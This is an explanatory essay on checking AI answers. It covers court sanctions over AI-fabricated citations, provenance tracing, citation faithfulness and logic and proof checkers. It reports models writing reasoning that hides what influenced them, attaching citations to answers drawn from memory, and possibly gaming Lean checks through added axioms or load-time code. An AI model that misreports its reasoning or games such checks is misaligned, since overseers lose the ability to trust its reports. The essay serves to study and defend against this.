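The database consists of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. Many didn't lead to a penalty. Of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers, Vaquill found 116 marked as professional sanctions. People representing themselves account for another 885. The database can't be used to work out what share of filings contain such errors, because nobody knows how many go unnoticed. Misdescribed cases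 are probably undercounted, since someone has to read the cited case to notice the error.

On 18 February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500. Her reply brief contained quotations, citations and assertions that the cases she cited didn't support. The court found that she had used AI to draft "a substantial portion, if not all" of the brief, had failed to check it, and had not been forthcoming when the court asked for an explanation.

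Tools made for lawyers have led to the same problem. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), an appointed defense lawyer in a criminal appeal had a staff member draft the briefs with CoCounsel, which Casetext had said did not make up facts. The main brief contained inaccurate quotations and misrepresented holdings, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*. The court removed the lawyer from the case and denied him payment for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

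Some states are now writing the duty to check into their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes one state's requirement that filers verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer who read this narrowly could confirm the name, volume and page of *Robers* and still file a brief that states the opposite of its holding. Texas has proposed a rule that explicitly mentions holdings. According to Demir, it would require anyone who signs a filing to declare that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

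## Tracing an answer to the text it was based on

The tenant's assistant may have cited clause 12 without using it. For example, it may have answered "60 days" because that notice period is common in the leases it was trained on. Checking whether citations support their claims, as the Stanford researchers did with legal tools, can't reveal this, because the text is the same either way.

An answer's *provenance* is the record of which inputs it came from. Database software can keep this record because it follows a query step by step. A language model keeps no such record, so researchers try to reconstruct provenance afterwards, mostly by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the results.

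### The smallest text that gives the same answer

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) look for a small part of the input that is enough to produce the same answer. They work with journalists who are building a statewide database of police use of force from more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. When a model extracts an officer's name from a 35-page file, the journalists often have to read the whole file to check the name.

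Let L(T, Q) be the answer that model L gives to question Q when it receives text T. A selection P of sentences from T, in their original order, is *verifiable provenance* if L(P, Q) is equivalent to L(T, Q). Provenance is *minimal* if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer. Two answers are equivalent if they are identical or if a language model judges that they mean the same thing, as with "2012" and "year 2012".

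A text of n sentences has 2ⁿ possible selections, far too many to test. The researchers' program, BLIP, searches as follows.

1. It runs the model on the full text and records the answer.
2. It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by their relevance to the question and answer.
3. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until the model gives the recorded answer. If about eight blocks aren't enough, it switches to a binary search through the ranking.
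4. It removes sentences from what is left, starting at the end. If the answer stays the same, it doubles the number of sentences it removes next. If the answer changes, it puts the sentences back and returns to removing one at a time.
5. It repeats step 4 until a full pass removes nothing.

The final pass guarantees that the selection is minimal, because the program has tried removing each remaining sentence and the answer changed every time. A smaller selection can still exist. If sentence 1 alone gives the same answer, and so do sentences 1, 2 and 3 together, but no two of them do, the program can stop at three. Such cases were rare. In at least 96% of the tasks in each of three question sets, Lin and colleagues found that the removed sentences could be added back one at a time, in some order, without changing the answer.

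The table gives results for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Cost is the cost of the search relative to answering the question once on the full text. The last column shows how often the larger GPT-4o chose sentences that reproduced an answer when asked to list the sentences it was based on.

| Texts | Average tokens | Text that remained | Cost of search | Time | GPT-4o's own list reproduced the answer |
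|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 8,972 | 3.3% | 1.3× | 8.0 s | 65% |
| Wikipedia (NL_DEV) | 7,957 | 4.6% | 1.1× | 8.3 s | 77% |
| Wikipedia (HotpotQA) | 1,233 | 7.9% | 1.1× | 4.0 s | 79% |
| Legal contracts | 9,964 | 2.8% | 1.4× | 9.8 s | 71% |
| Medical texts | 891 | 11.3% | 1.2× | 4.2 s | 76% |

The search is cheap partly because it removes sentences from the end of the text. This leaves the start of the prompt unchanged, and model providers charge less for a start they have already processed. By comparison, removing sentences one at a time from the full text took more than two hours on the scientific papers and cost over 100 times as much as answering the question.

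BLIP's selections reproduced the answer in every case because the program returns only selections that have passed this test. The guarantee depends on the model that compares answers, and such models were right about 94% of the time on 2,000 pairs of sentences with known labels. It also requires the answering model to give the same answer when run again. In 50 runs of each question with greedy decoding, the most common answer accounted for 97% to 99.8% of runs on average, counting answers with the same meaning as one.

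Eight people rated how useful the selections were for judging an answer, giving them an average of 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary similarity search. The study didn't test whether the selections helped people catch wrong answers.

### When the selection misleads a reader

Text that is enough for a model to answer a question may not be enough for a person. Lin and colleagues call a selection of text *true provenance* if it lets a person arrive at the same answer as the model. True provenance doesn't exist if the model's answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous. For example, "the revenue of Amazon" could mean revenue for a month, a quarter or a year.

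Verifiable provenance can be *unstable* even when the answer is right, meaning that a minimal selection isn't meaningful for that kind of question. For example, the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, but the number 3 alone also has an average of 3, so the program could return it as the entire basis for the answer. Questions with upper limits have a similar problem. If someone asks which officers a file mentions at most three times, one mention of each officer may reproduce the list, but a reader needs all the mentions to check it.

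Provenance is *spurious* if the question is suitable but the model makes a wrong judgement during the search. For example, it might fail to recognise that the right sentence is enough. A coincidence can also mislead it, as when a model asked what year a paper appeared finds the same year in the paper's reference list, next to somebody else's work. BLIP can return several selections so that a person can reject a bad one. Finding up to five raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times the cost of the original question.

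Suppose the tenant's assistant receives the whole lease, including the addendum, and answers "60 days". BLIP deletes the text the model doesn't need to produce that answer, including the addendum, and leaves clause 12, from which the model again answers "60 days". The clause is verifiable and minimal provenance, but no true provenance exists because the answer is wrong. The search has also deleted the only passage that would have shown the tenant the mistake.

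### Estimating the influence of each sentence

BLIP finds text that is sufficient for an answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each sentence contributed to the answer. It calls this *contributive* attribution, as opposed to *corroborative* attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement. The two can differ when a model misreads a sentence, because that sentence caused the resulting claim even though nothing in the text supports it.

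ContextCite removes a random selection of sentences from the context and computes the probability that the model would now give to its original answer. It does this repeatedly, then fits a simple formula that predicts the probability based on which sentences were present. The formula adds up a score for each sentence present. Because this sum can take any value while a probability must stay between 0 and 1, the formula uses log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

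With invented numbers for the lease, five runs might look like this.

| Clause 12 | Addendum | Rent clause | Probability of "60 days" | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | 73.1% | 1 |
| present | removed | present | 88.1% | 2 |
| removed | present | present | 4.7% | −3 |
| removed | removed | present | 11.9% | −2 |
| present | removed | removed | 88.1% | 2 |

Let c, a and r be 1 if the clause, the addendum and the rent clause are present, and 0 if not. The following formula fits all five runs:

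log odds = −2 + 4c − 1a + 0r.

Clause 12 scores 4, so including it multiplies the odds of "60 days" by e⁴, or about 55. The rent clause has no effect. The addendum scores −1 because it makes the answer less likely. This negative score could help the tenant find a passage that conflicts with the answer. But if the model had ignored the addendum completely, its score would be zero.

Real results don't fit a formula exactly, and a document may have more sentences than anyone wants to test. ContextCite therefore uses a method called LASSO, which minimises

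Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

Here yᵢ is the measured log odds in run i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, wⱼ is the score of sentence j, and λ sets the strength of the second term. That term penalises every score that isn't zero, so the method favours explanations with few sentences. Models usually do rely on only a few sentences of a text, and favouring such explanations saves a lot of computation. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough, whereas ordinary regression would need at least 98.

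Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models. Removing the sentences it ranked highest lowered the probability of the answer more than removing those chosen by other methods, such as measuring similarity or the model's internal attention. In a separate test with prompt injections, ContextCite gave the attacker's text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

These scores are estimates with no guarantee for a particular answer. Lin and colleagues object that the top-scoring sentences may not reproduce the answer, but suggest BLIP could use such scores to rank its blocks. ContextCite also needs the probability of a given answer, which many commercial services don't reveal, while BLIP needs only the answers.

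### Citations added after the answer

Some systems write an answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards. Wallat and colleagues point out that citations from such a system are unfaithful by design, because the search played no part in producing the answer. If a model writes the answer and citation together, the citation may be faithful, but nothing guarantees it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation *post-rationalised* if the model answers from memory and then picks a passage that seems to fit. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

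That figure may not be a good guide to other systems. Khan and Bhuyan, who moved citations by planting four words of an answer in an uncited passage, criticise the earlier test for having no control. The earlier test also counted only cases in which the planted words reappeared in the new answer, but Khan and Bhuyan found that the words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them.

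One version of their own test would have been misleading without a control. They planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and the model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, which alone would suggest that planting had a strong effect. Without the planted words, the model cited the passage 100% of the time, because they had chosen passages that it already cited.

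In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) change a fact in the source instead. In the lease example, this would mean changing clause 12 to 75 days and asking again. The assistant has followed the text if it answers "75 days" and relied on memory if it still answers "60 days". The researchers tested six open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, changing dates and other numbers in passages mostly from Wikipedia.

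Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from the model's memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims had a citation, even though the edit had removed the stated value from every passage. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) found a possible reason by looking inside another model, which, according to Abbas and colleagues, chose its citations by shallow cues, in parallel with writing the answer.

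The rates depend heavily on the edit. For a model with 7 billion parameters, moving a date by 2 to 5 years gave a rate of 4.6%, while moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. A model may reject an absurd date after reading the passage, and the test would still count this as memory. An earlier version of the test left the true date in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the rates.

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether other methods could detect the answers from memory. They measured how often a method rated a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the text, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Entailment models scored between 0.45 and 0.55. The researchers attribute this to the model citing a passage that agrees with its answer even when it answers from memory, so checking whether the passage supports the answer reveals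 no problem.

This argument is sound for ordinary use, where a model's memory and the document often agree. It doesn't explain the test result, because the edit left no passage that agreed with the model's memory. For the 7-billion-parameter model, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the stated value, so a text search for the number would have caught all of them. The entailment model rated these answers as slightly better supported than the others. The test mainly shows that entailment models can overlook a changed number.

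ContextCite scored 0.507 on the same model. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 35 positive cases, but Abbas and colleagues also see a reason for the score. Deleting a passage shows how much it raises the probability of a claim, but a passage can raise that probability without being the claim's source. For example, if the lease repeats its notice period on a summary page, deleting clause 12 may change little even if the model took its answer from that clause.

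The best methods compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the point where the answer stated the disputed value. They averaged 0.79, but even at their most precise, fewer than half of their warnings were correct. The researchers think the comparison detects whether a model could produce the value without the passages, rather than whether it did. The 7-billion-parameter model could give the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases.

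BLIP has this problem too. If a model would answer "60 days" without seeing the lease, the search could end with an irrelevant sentence or none at all, even if the model had relied on clause 12 when it was there.

### Tracing a claim through several steps

An answer may be several steps away from its sources. A property manager's system might summarise every document, combine the summaries for each tenant, and answer questions from the combined version. A mistake can enter at any step, and comparing the answer with the original documents doesn't show where.

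*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) traces the claims in an answer back through the intermediate texts the system wrote. It needs a graph that records every piece of text and which earlier texts the system used to write it. VeriTrail splits the final answer into separate claims and works backwards. At each step, a language model selects sentences that suggest the claim is true or false, then judges whether they fully support it. If they do, VeriTrail moves to the inputs of the texts that contained the evidence, and continues until it reaches the original sources.

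*VeriTrail*, Microsoft's own account of the method, gives the example of a claim that American legislators had tried to address the cost of diabetes supplies. VeriTrail traced the claim through three intermediate texts to a quotation in the source about a North Carolina bill to cap insulin prices. Another claim blamed slow car sales in China partly on the difficulty of repairing electric-car batteries. None of the intermediate texts that VeriTrail checked fully supported this claim, so it located the error in the last step, where the model wrote the answer.

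When VeriTrail finds no support for a claim, it can check further back in case the model missed some evidence. The user sets how many failures in a row end the search. A higher limit costs more to run but makes VeriTrail less likely to reject a supported claim.

Every sentence in the evidence trail is guaranteed to exist, because a program numbers the sentences and discards any number the model invents. Deterministic Quoting gives a similar guarantee. If the graph is accurate, each text in the trail was also an input to the next. But a model chooses the sentences and makes the judgements, so these aren't guaranteed to be right. A text can also be an input and support a claim without having caused it.

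In tests on novels and news articles, VeriTrail detected unsupported claims better than the alternatives, except on one measure with one of the language models. The processes were large, with an average of 114,368 pieces of text per graph in one set. Microsoft offers VeriTrail only for research.

VeriTrail could catch the lease error if the property manager's system summarised the addendum correctly but left it out of the combined summary. When tracing "60 days" back, VeriTrail would examine everything that went into the combined summary, including the summary of the addendum, and the model might detect the conflict. If the system had never received the addendum, the claim would trace back to clause 12 with no sign of an error.

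### The model's own account of its reasoning

Many models write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Like the assistant's remark that it found no later amendment, a chain of thought describes a process but doesn't guarantee that the process happened.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models' accounts of their own reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time on average across six kinds of hint, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

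They also trained a model with rewards for correct answers to see whether its accounts would become more faithful. The rate improved at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. A reader who relied on these accounts would usually have missed something that changed the answer. The reasoning the models did write may still have been useful, and newer models may report such influences more often.

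Evidence from 2026 on citations, which Wallat and colleagues treat as a form of self-explanation, supports the same conclusion. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that their developers had trained with rewards for correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful than those of the model they all started from. On one set of Wikipedia questions, planted words drew the citation for 14.8% of the original model's claims and 13.6% to 18.6% of the agents'. The test could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so there may still be a small improvement. Khan and Bhuyan also cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that the written reasoning of two of these agents didn't always match their searches or their answers.

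Models' answers sometimes accurately describe a conflict between the source and what the model remembers. In about a quarter of the cases that Abbas and colleagues ran on their largest model, the answer included both the altered value and the remembered one, and stated that the source looked wrong. Such a warning would help the tenant. But when the same model answered from memory without a warning, it still attached a citation 89% of the time.

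### A verdict computed from its explanation

*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2022) checks claims against Wikipedia. It computes its verdict from the proof it displays, which avoids a gap between the verdict and its explanation. A language model first pairs each part of the claim with a part of the evidence and labels the relation between them, for example as equivalent, mutually exclusive or unrelated.

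The system then applies a fixed set of rules to the labels in order. The verdict starts as "supported" and stays there as long as the parts are equivalent. A mutually exclusive pair changes it to "refuted", and an unrelated pair changes it to "not enough information". Anyone can repeat this calculation by hand. The explanation is faithful by construction because the rules use only the labels shown. In the researchers' tests, people predicted the system's decisions more accurately from these proofs than from the evidence alone.

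Suppose a system of this kind checks the claim that the tenant must give 60 days' notice. Given the addendum as evidence, it should label "60 days" and "30 days" as mutually exclusive and return "refuted". Given only clause 12, it finds that every part of the claim matches and returns "supported". That verdict is wrong, even though the proof faithfully shows how the system reached it.

The labels can also be wrong, and the proof doesn't explain why the model chose them. If the model had the addendum but labelled "60 days" and "30 days" as equivalent, the rules would again return "supported". A reader could at least see this mistake, because the proof would show the two numbers side by side.

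## Checking answers against rules written in logic

ProoFVer compares the words of a claim with the words of a passage. Rules in a refund policy or a statute usually have conditions, so a checker also has to work out what they imply in a particular case. If someone writes the rules in formal logic, the checker can do this with a *constraint solver*, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of formulas. The result is a content guarantee that the answer follows from the rules. This guarantee depends on accurate translations of both the rules and the conversation into logic.

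### A refund rule in logic

Suppose a shop allows a refund if at most 30 days have passed since the purchase and the customer has a receipt. A translator, usually a language model, picks three variables: *days*, a whole number, and *receipt* and *refund*, which are each true or false. The rule becomes

refund ↔ (days ≤ 30 ∧ receipt).

The double arrow means that the shop allows a refund exactly when both conditions hold. The shop wrote only "if", which the translator chose to read as "if and only if". Read literally, the policy doesn't rule out a refund after 43 days.

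The translator also turns the customer's message into facts and the assistant's answer into a claim. The solver then searches twice for values that fit the rules and the facts, once with the claim true and once with the claim false.

| Values with the claim true | Values with the claim false | Result |
|---|---|---|
| exist | don't exist | The claim follows from the rules |
| don't exist | exist | The claim contradicts the rules |
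| exist | exist | Undetermined |
| don't exist | don't exist | The facts or rules contradict each other |

On 16 October, a customer writes, "I bought this kettle last month and still have the receipt. Can I return it?" The assistant answers yes. The translator enters days = 30 and receipt = true, with the claim refund = true. Under the rule, these values are inconsistent with refund = false, so the solver approves the refund. But the customer bought the kettle on 3 September, 43 days earlier. With days = 43, the solver would have found that the answer contradicts the rule.

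The solver made no mistake in either case. A more careful translation would have entered 16 ≤ days ≤ 45, because a purchase in September was between 16 and 45 days old. The solver would then have returned "undetermined", and the assistant could have asked for the date. Constrained decoding, the method that keeps citations valid, can force a model to write a well-formed formula, but it would not have ruled out days = 30, which is also well formed.

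### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has sold a checker of this kind since August 2025. AWS describes the steps in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* and *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*.

1. A company uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. Language models extract variables and rules from it, which together form a *policy*.
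2. The service produces a report that links each rule to statements in the document and scores how completely and accurately the policy represents them.
3. The company reviews the policy, tests it on sample questions and answers, and saves a fixed version.
4. When a customer asks something, several language models independently translate the question and answer into logic.
5. The service computes a confidence score, which is the share of models whose translations mean the same thing. If the score is below a threshold that the company chose, the service reports an ambiguous translation.
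6. Otherwise, a solver checks the translation and returns a result with the relevant rules.
7. The company's own software decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the customer for more information. The service itself doesn't block anything.

In AWS's example, full-time employees qualify for parental leave after more than 12 months. An employee writes that she works full time and has been there for 18 months, and the assistant tells her she is eligible. The service returns VALID, its name for a claim that follows from the rules. It calls the other three results in the table INVALID, SATISFIABLE and IMPOSSIBLE. With SATISFIABLE, it also gives one scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false, which helps a developer see what information is missing.

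An IMPOSSIBLE result would be useful to the tenant. If her landlord uploaded the lease with its addendum, and the service extracted a notice period of 60 days from the lease and 30 days from the addendum, no values could satisfy both rules. The service would return IMPOSSIBLE instead of approving "60 days". Like ProoFVer, it would miss the error if it had only the original lease.

AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningValidFinding*, a reference page for programmers, defines a VALID result as one in which the claims are "definitively true". But the service takes the facts from the conversation without checking them. It also ignores anything the policy has no variable for. In AWS's example, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service could return VALID if no variable records whether a note is fake, although it will probably list the note among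 the parts it couldn't translate.

AWS says translation accuracy depends most on the descriptions that developers write for their variables. It recommends including conversions, such as "2 years = 24 months". A shop that followed this advice might write "1 month = 30 days" in the description of *days*. Every model could then translate "last month" as 30, and the wrong translation would get the highest possible confidence score. AWS also advises against policies that require the translation step to compute or interpret a value, but customers will often use phrases like "last month" that require this.

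### The vendor's accuracy figure

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) doesn't describe the test behind the figure in its title or define "verification accuracy". "Up to" suggests a best case, and the figure could mean several things. Suppose a checker is given 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct. It approves 495 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and reports the other 500 as ambiguous. 99% of its approvals are right, but it has reached no verdict on half of the answers. A buyer needs to know both how many wrong answers the service approves and how many correct ones it fails to approve.

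AWS's marketing also makes stronger claims than its documentation. *Prove It, Part 1*, an AWS article for start-ups, contrasts statistical claims with the result of an automated reasoning system: "There is no confidence interval." That is fair for the solver's step, but the translation step may contain errors, according to the documentation, and the service gives each translation a confidence score.

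Independent error rates are hard to find. *The cure?* (2025), by the outside consultancy tecRacer, is a hands-on account of how to call the service and read its results. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) presents research on translating policies and checking text against them, but nearly everyone who wrote it works for AWS.

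### Two Texas codes, translated there and back

An expert can compare a few formulas with the original text, but checking a whole statute takes much longer. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested an automatic way to find bad translations. They ran it on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, with Claude Opus 4.6 and with GPT-5.2.

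1. The model translates a rule into a formula, using a fixed vocabulary for the subject.
2. In a separate call, it translates the formula back into English without seeing the rule.
3. In another call, it translates this English into a second formula.
4. A solver looks for a situation in which the two formulas give different results. If there is none, they are equivalent.

When the formulas differed, a model judged which step had first lost some of the meaning. The system then repaired that step, redid the later steps and tested again, up to three times. The researchers compared this method with repairing a random step and with starting over. The table shows how often the two formulas ended up equivalent.

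| Rules | Model | No repair | Random step | Starting over | Diagnosed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

Diagnosis worked less well for GPT-5.2 because it identified the first step as the faulty one in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife diagnoses. This was largely because its instructions were to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When Claude diagnosed the faults and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the success rates rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife. Two repeats of the experiment gave fairly similar results, although Claude's small advantage over starting again on the wildlife rules disappeared.

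These rates measure agreement between two formulas, not accuracy. To see whether rules whose formulas agreed were more likely to keep their meaning, Amrollahi and colleagues used an entailment model to compare each original rule with its English back-translation. They counted a rule as having drifted if the model classified the two texts as contradictory or unrelated. Before any repair, 15.1% of the rules that passed the solver's test had drifted, compared with 24.1% of those that failed.

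Repair doesn't seem to have made this worse, though it could have pushed the formulas to agree without making them more faithful. Counting each rule once per model, 258 passed before repair and 378 after the diagnosed repairs, and the drift rate among them stayed at 15.1%. This measure is rough because entailment models can miss a changed number, as Abbas and colleagues found with citations.

One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were fully faithful to the rule, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had one detail wrong. The formulas that passed were faithful more often, but if the test had no connection with faithfulness, a gap this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in five.

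### Why agreement isn't proof

A failed roundtrip can be a false alarm because the first formula may be right and a later step wrong. For instance, when a rule suspended a duty under a certain condition, the back-translation sometimes restated this exception as a positive rule, and the second formula then reversed the exception's meaning.

A wrong translation can also pass the roundtrip, because only the first step uses the original text. If that step turns "last month" into 30 days, the second can write "30 days ago" and the third can turn that back into 30 days, so the two formulas match. Amrollahi and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the first formula omits one of a rule's conditions. If the second and third steps were perfect, every first formula would pass, right or wrong. Agreement is still some evidence of a good translation, probably because a rule that is hard to translate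 once is hard to translate again.

The researchers also translated each rule on its own, although statutes often refer to other sections. A rule can therefore pass even if its formula lacks a definition or exception from another section.

Other methods check the formal statement against the original text. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) looks for wrong formal statements of theorems and program requirements. One model translates each statement into English and another compares the translation with the original, so the final judgement depends on a model.

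*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) avoids this with a hand-built grammar of English. The program derives the possible logical readings of a sentence and accepts a model's formula if it is equivalent to any of them. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book, or that each read a book, possibly a different one. The program declines to answer if it can't analyse a sentence fully. On four sets of test sentences, its answers were almost always right, and roundtrip methods did substantially worse. However, a grammar can't determine how many days ago "last month" was, because that depends on the calendar.

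### Rules that hold whatever the model does

*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) presents the Formal Context Protocol, a method for checking whether code, hardware designs, text and assistants fulfil the request made of them. It separates *conformance* from *fidelity*. Conformance is whether the product satisfies a formal reading of a requirement, which a solver can often decide. Fidelity is whether that reading means what the person wanted. No procedure can prove fidelity, but if two readings give different results in some example, at least one of them must be wrong. The protocol shows such examples to the person who made the request.

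One of Shashank's tests uses an online store's returns assistant with seven tools and eleven rules. The model proposes an action, and the surrounding software decides whether to carry it out. The solver checks this software without assuming anything about what the model proposes, so the result covers any proposal from any model, including after a prompt injection.

A rule is *enforced* if it holds for every possible proposal. It is *delegated* if the software alone can't guarantee it, but it holds as long as the model's proposals follow it. It is *broken* if it can fail even when the model's proposals follow it.

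The software blocks any refund over $150, whatever the model proposes, so the store's rule about these refunds is enforced if it only forbids the assistant to pay them. If the rule also requires the assistant to hand the customer over to a human, it is delegated, because the software relies on the model to propose the handover. The instructions could be read either way, so only the store could settle which meaning it wanted.

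A version of the assistant that carried out every proposal delegated all nine rules that the solver could check. The solver's first counterexample was a $406 refund in the first turn. A guarded version, with 91 lines of decision code, enforced eight of the nine. It broke the other because the instructions conflicted. The assistant had to hand over at once if a customer pressed the "Talk to a human" button, but it also had to ask whether there was anything else before ending the conversation.

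Ordinary testing could easily miss the difference between an enforced rule and a delegated one. Shashank planted eight one-line bugs in the guarded version, and six of them turned an enforced rule into a delegated one. Such a bug has no visible effect as long as the model follows the rule. In 18 test conversations with three Claude models, the guard never had to block a proposal.

The shop's 30-day limit works the same way. If the software takes the purchase date from the order record and counts the days itself, it can enforce the limit for any model, provided the record is right. If it instead accepts a number of days that a model inferred from "last month", it can block any refund where that number is over 30, but enforcing the actual limit still depends on the model inferring the number correctly.

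### When models make the same mistake

Amazon's confidence score uses agreement between models as evidence that a translation is right. This evidence is stronger if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each misread "last month" as 30 days in 10% of conversations. When all three make this mistake, the confidence score is 1.0. This will happen in 0.1% of conversations if their errors are independent, but in 10% if they always err together.

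Shashank's tests suggest that shared errors are common. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each wrote programs and accompanying tests for ten short requests. Every request contained a planted contradiction, such as a rule to keep retrying a payment until it succeeds and another to stop after three attempts. All 30 programs passed their own tests, and all 30 violated the request, which was unavoidable because no program could satisfy contradictory rules. More tellingly, all three models resolved the contradiction the same way in nine of the ten tasks. In eight of those, their programs also behaved identically in every case tried.

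The models' summaries mentioned the contradiction in 25 of the 30 cases. But someone who compared only the programs would have seen that they agreed and might have concluded that the request was clear.

The protocol itself failed on a gift-card task. A card could hold at most $500, the program had to reject any load that would exceed this limit, and loads of $100 or more earned a $5 bonus. Under Shashank's literal reading, the program should accept a load of $495.01 on an empty card, because the load alone is under the limit. All three programs counted the bonus and rejected the load. Both models that had separately translated the request into logic also counted the bonus, so the protocol wrongly certified all three programs. A solver then proved that the programs satisfied this shared reading for any number of calls, which strengthened the proof but did not make the reading more faithful.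 Many people would count the bonus too, so the programs are wrong only under Shashank's reading.

All the models in these tests were Claude models, so they may be more alike than models from different companies. Shashank cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found correlated errors across different language models.

Disagreement was much more informative. In a study of four hardware designs, two models separately translated the same requirements into logic. All 45 of their disagreements involved a real error, while 9 of their 11 agreements were right. In the Texas study, by contrast, the researcher found that most of the failed formulas they reviewed were faithful. If two translations of the same text differ, at least one is wrong, but a roundtrip can fail in its later steps even when the formula is faithful.

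After the gift-card failure, Shashank added another model and instructed it to interpret the ambiguous phrase differently from the others. If the new interpretation changed the meaning of a requirement, the protocol referred the requirement to the person instead of certifying it. This removed all three false certificates but also withheld 12 of the 87 correct ones. A revised version withheld only 3. Shashank designed both versions after seeing the failure, and the second after seeing the first's results, so both still need to be tested on new tasks.

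## Machine-checked proofs of theorems and programs

A constraint solver can settle the refund rule because the rule has three variables and simple conditions. Most mathematical theorems cover infinitely many cases, and no program can decide all such statements, so a person or a model has to find a proof. A *proof assistant* is a program that can then check every step. Lean is the one AI companies use most.

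Lean offers the strongest guarantee of correct content available. If it accepts a proof and an audit finds no undeclared assumptions, the formal statement follows from a few axioms. This guarantee has no error rate and doesn't require a labeled sample of answers. But the formal statement is usually translated from ordinary language, and Lean doesn't check that the translation is accurate.

### How Lean checks a proof

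A very small theorem about the tenant's lease could look like this in Lean:

```
theorem notice (Addendum ThirtyDays : Prop)
    (rule : Addendum → ThirtyDays) (signed : Addendum) :
    ThirtyDays := rule signed
```

Everything before := is the formal statement. In words, if a signed addendum implies a 30-day notice period, and there is a signed addendum, then the notice period is 30 days. The last two words are the *proof term*. In Lean, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The term applies the function "rule" to "signed", which gives a proof of "ThirtyDays".

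A full check has five steps.

1. Someone writes the formal statement and any definitions it needs. Many definitions come from Mathlib, a large library that mathematicians review by hand.
2. A person or a model writes the proof, usually with *tactics*, which are commands such as "simplify this expression".
3. Lean converts the tactics into a proof term, which can be very long.
4. The *kernel*, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks that each part of the term has the right type and that the whole term proves the statement.
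5. An auditor asks Lean to list every axiom that the proof depends on.

Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, one governs how a proof may treat related objects as equal, and the third is the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on. Lean accepts a proof containing the placeholder "sorry" with a warning, but the list shows the placeholder. It also shows any axiom that a model has added, including one that asserts the theorem itself. One tactic runs compiled code in place of a full proof, which requires trusting Lean's compiler, and the list shows this too.

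Searching a Lean file for "sorry" won't catch an added axiom. The file can also run programs while it loads, and such a program could insert a theorem that the kernel never checked. A careful auditor therefore keeps the theorem statement in a separate file that the model can't edit and runs the kernel again on the finished proof.

An untrusted model can write the proof, because the kernel checks only the statement and the proof term. The model can guess or invent a lemma, and the worst outcome is normally a proof that fails. The kernel will also reject every attempted proof of a false statement, no matter how many a model submits, unless the kernel has a bug or the axioms contradict each other. Freivalds' test is weaker in this respect, since a server that could submit wrong products indefinitely would eventually get one accepted.

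### The translation gap

The *translation gap* is the difference between what a natural-language statement means and what its formalisation says. It can come from a single symbol.

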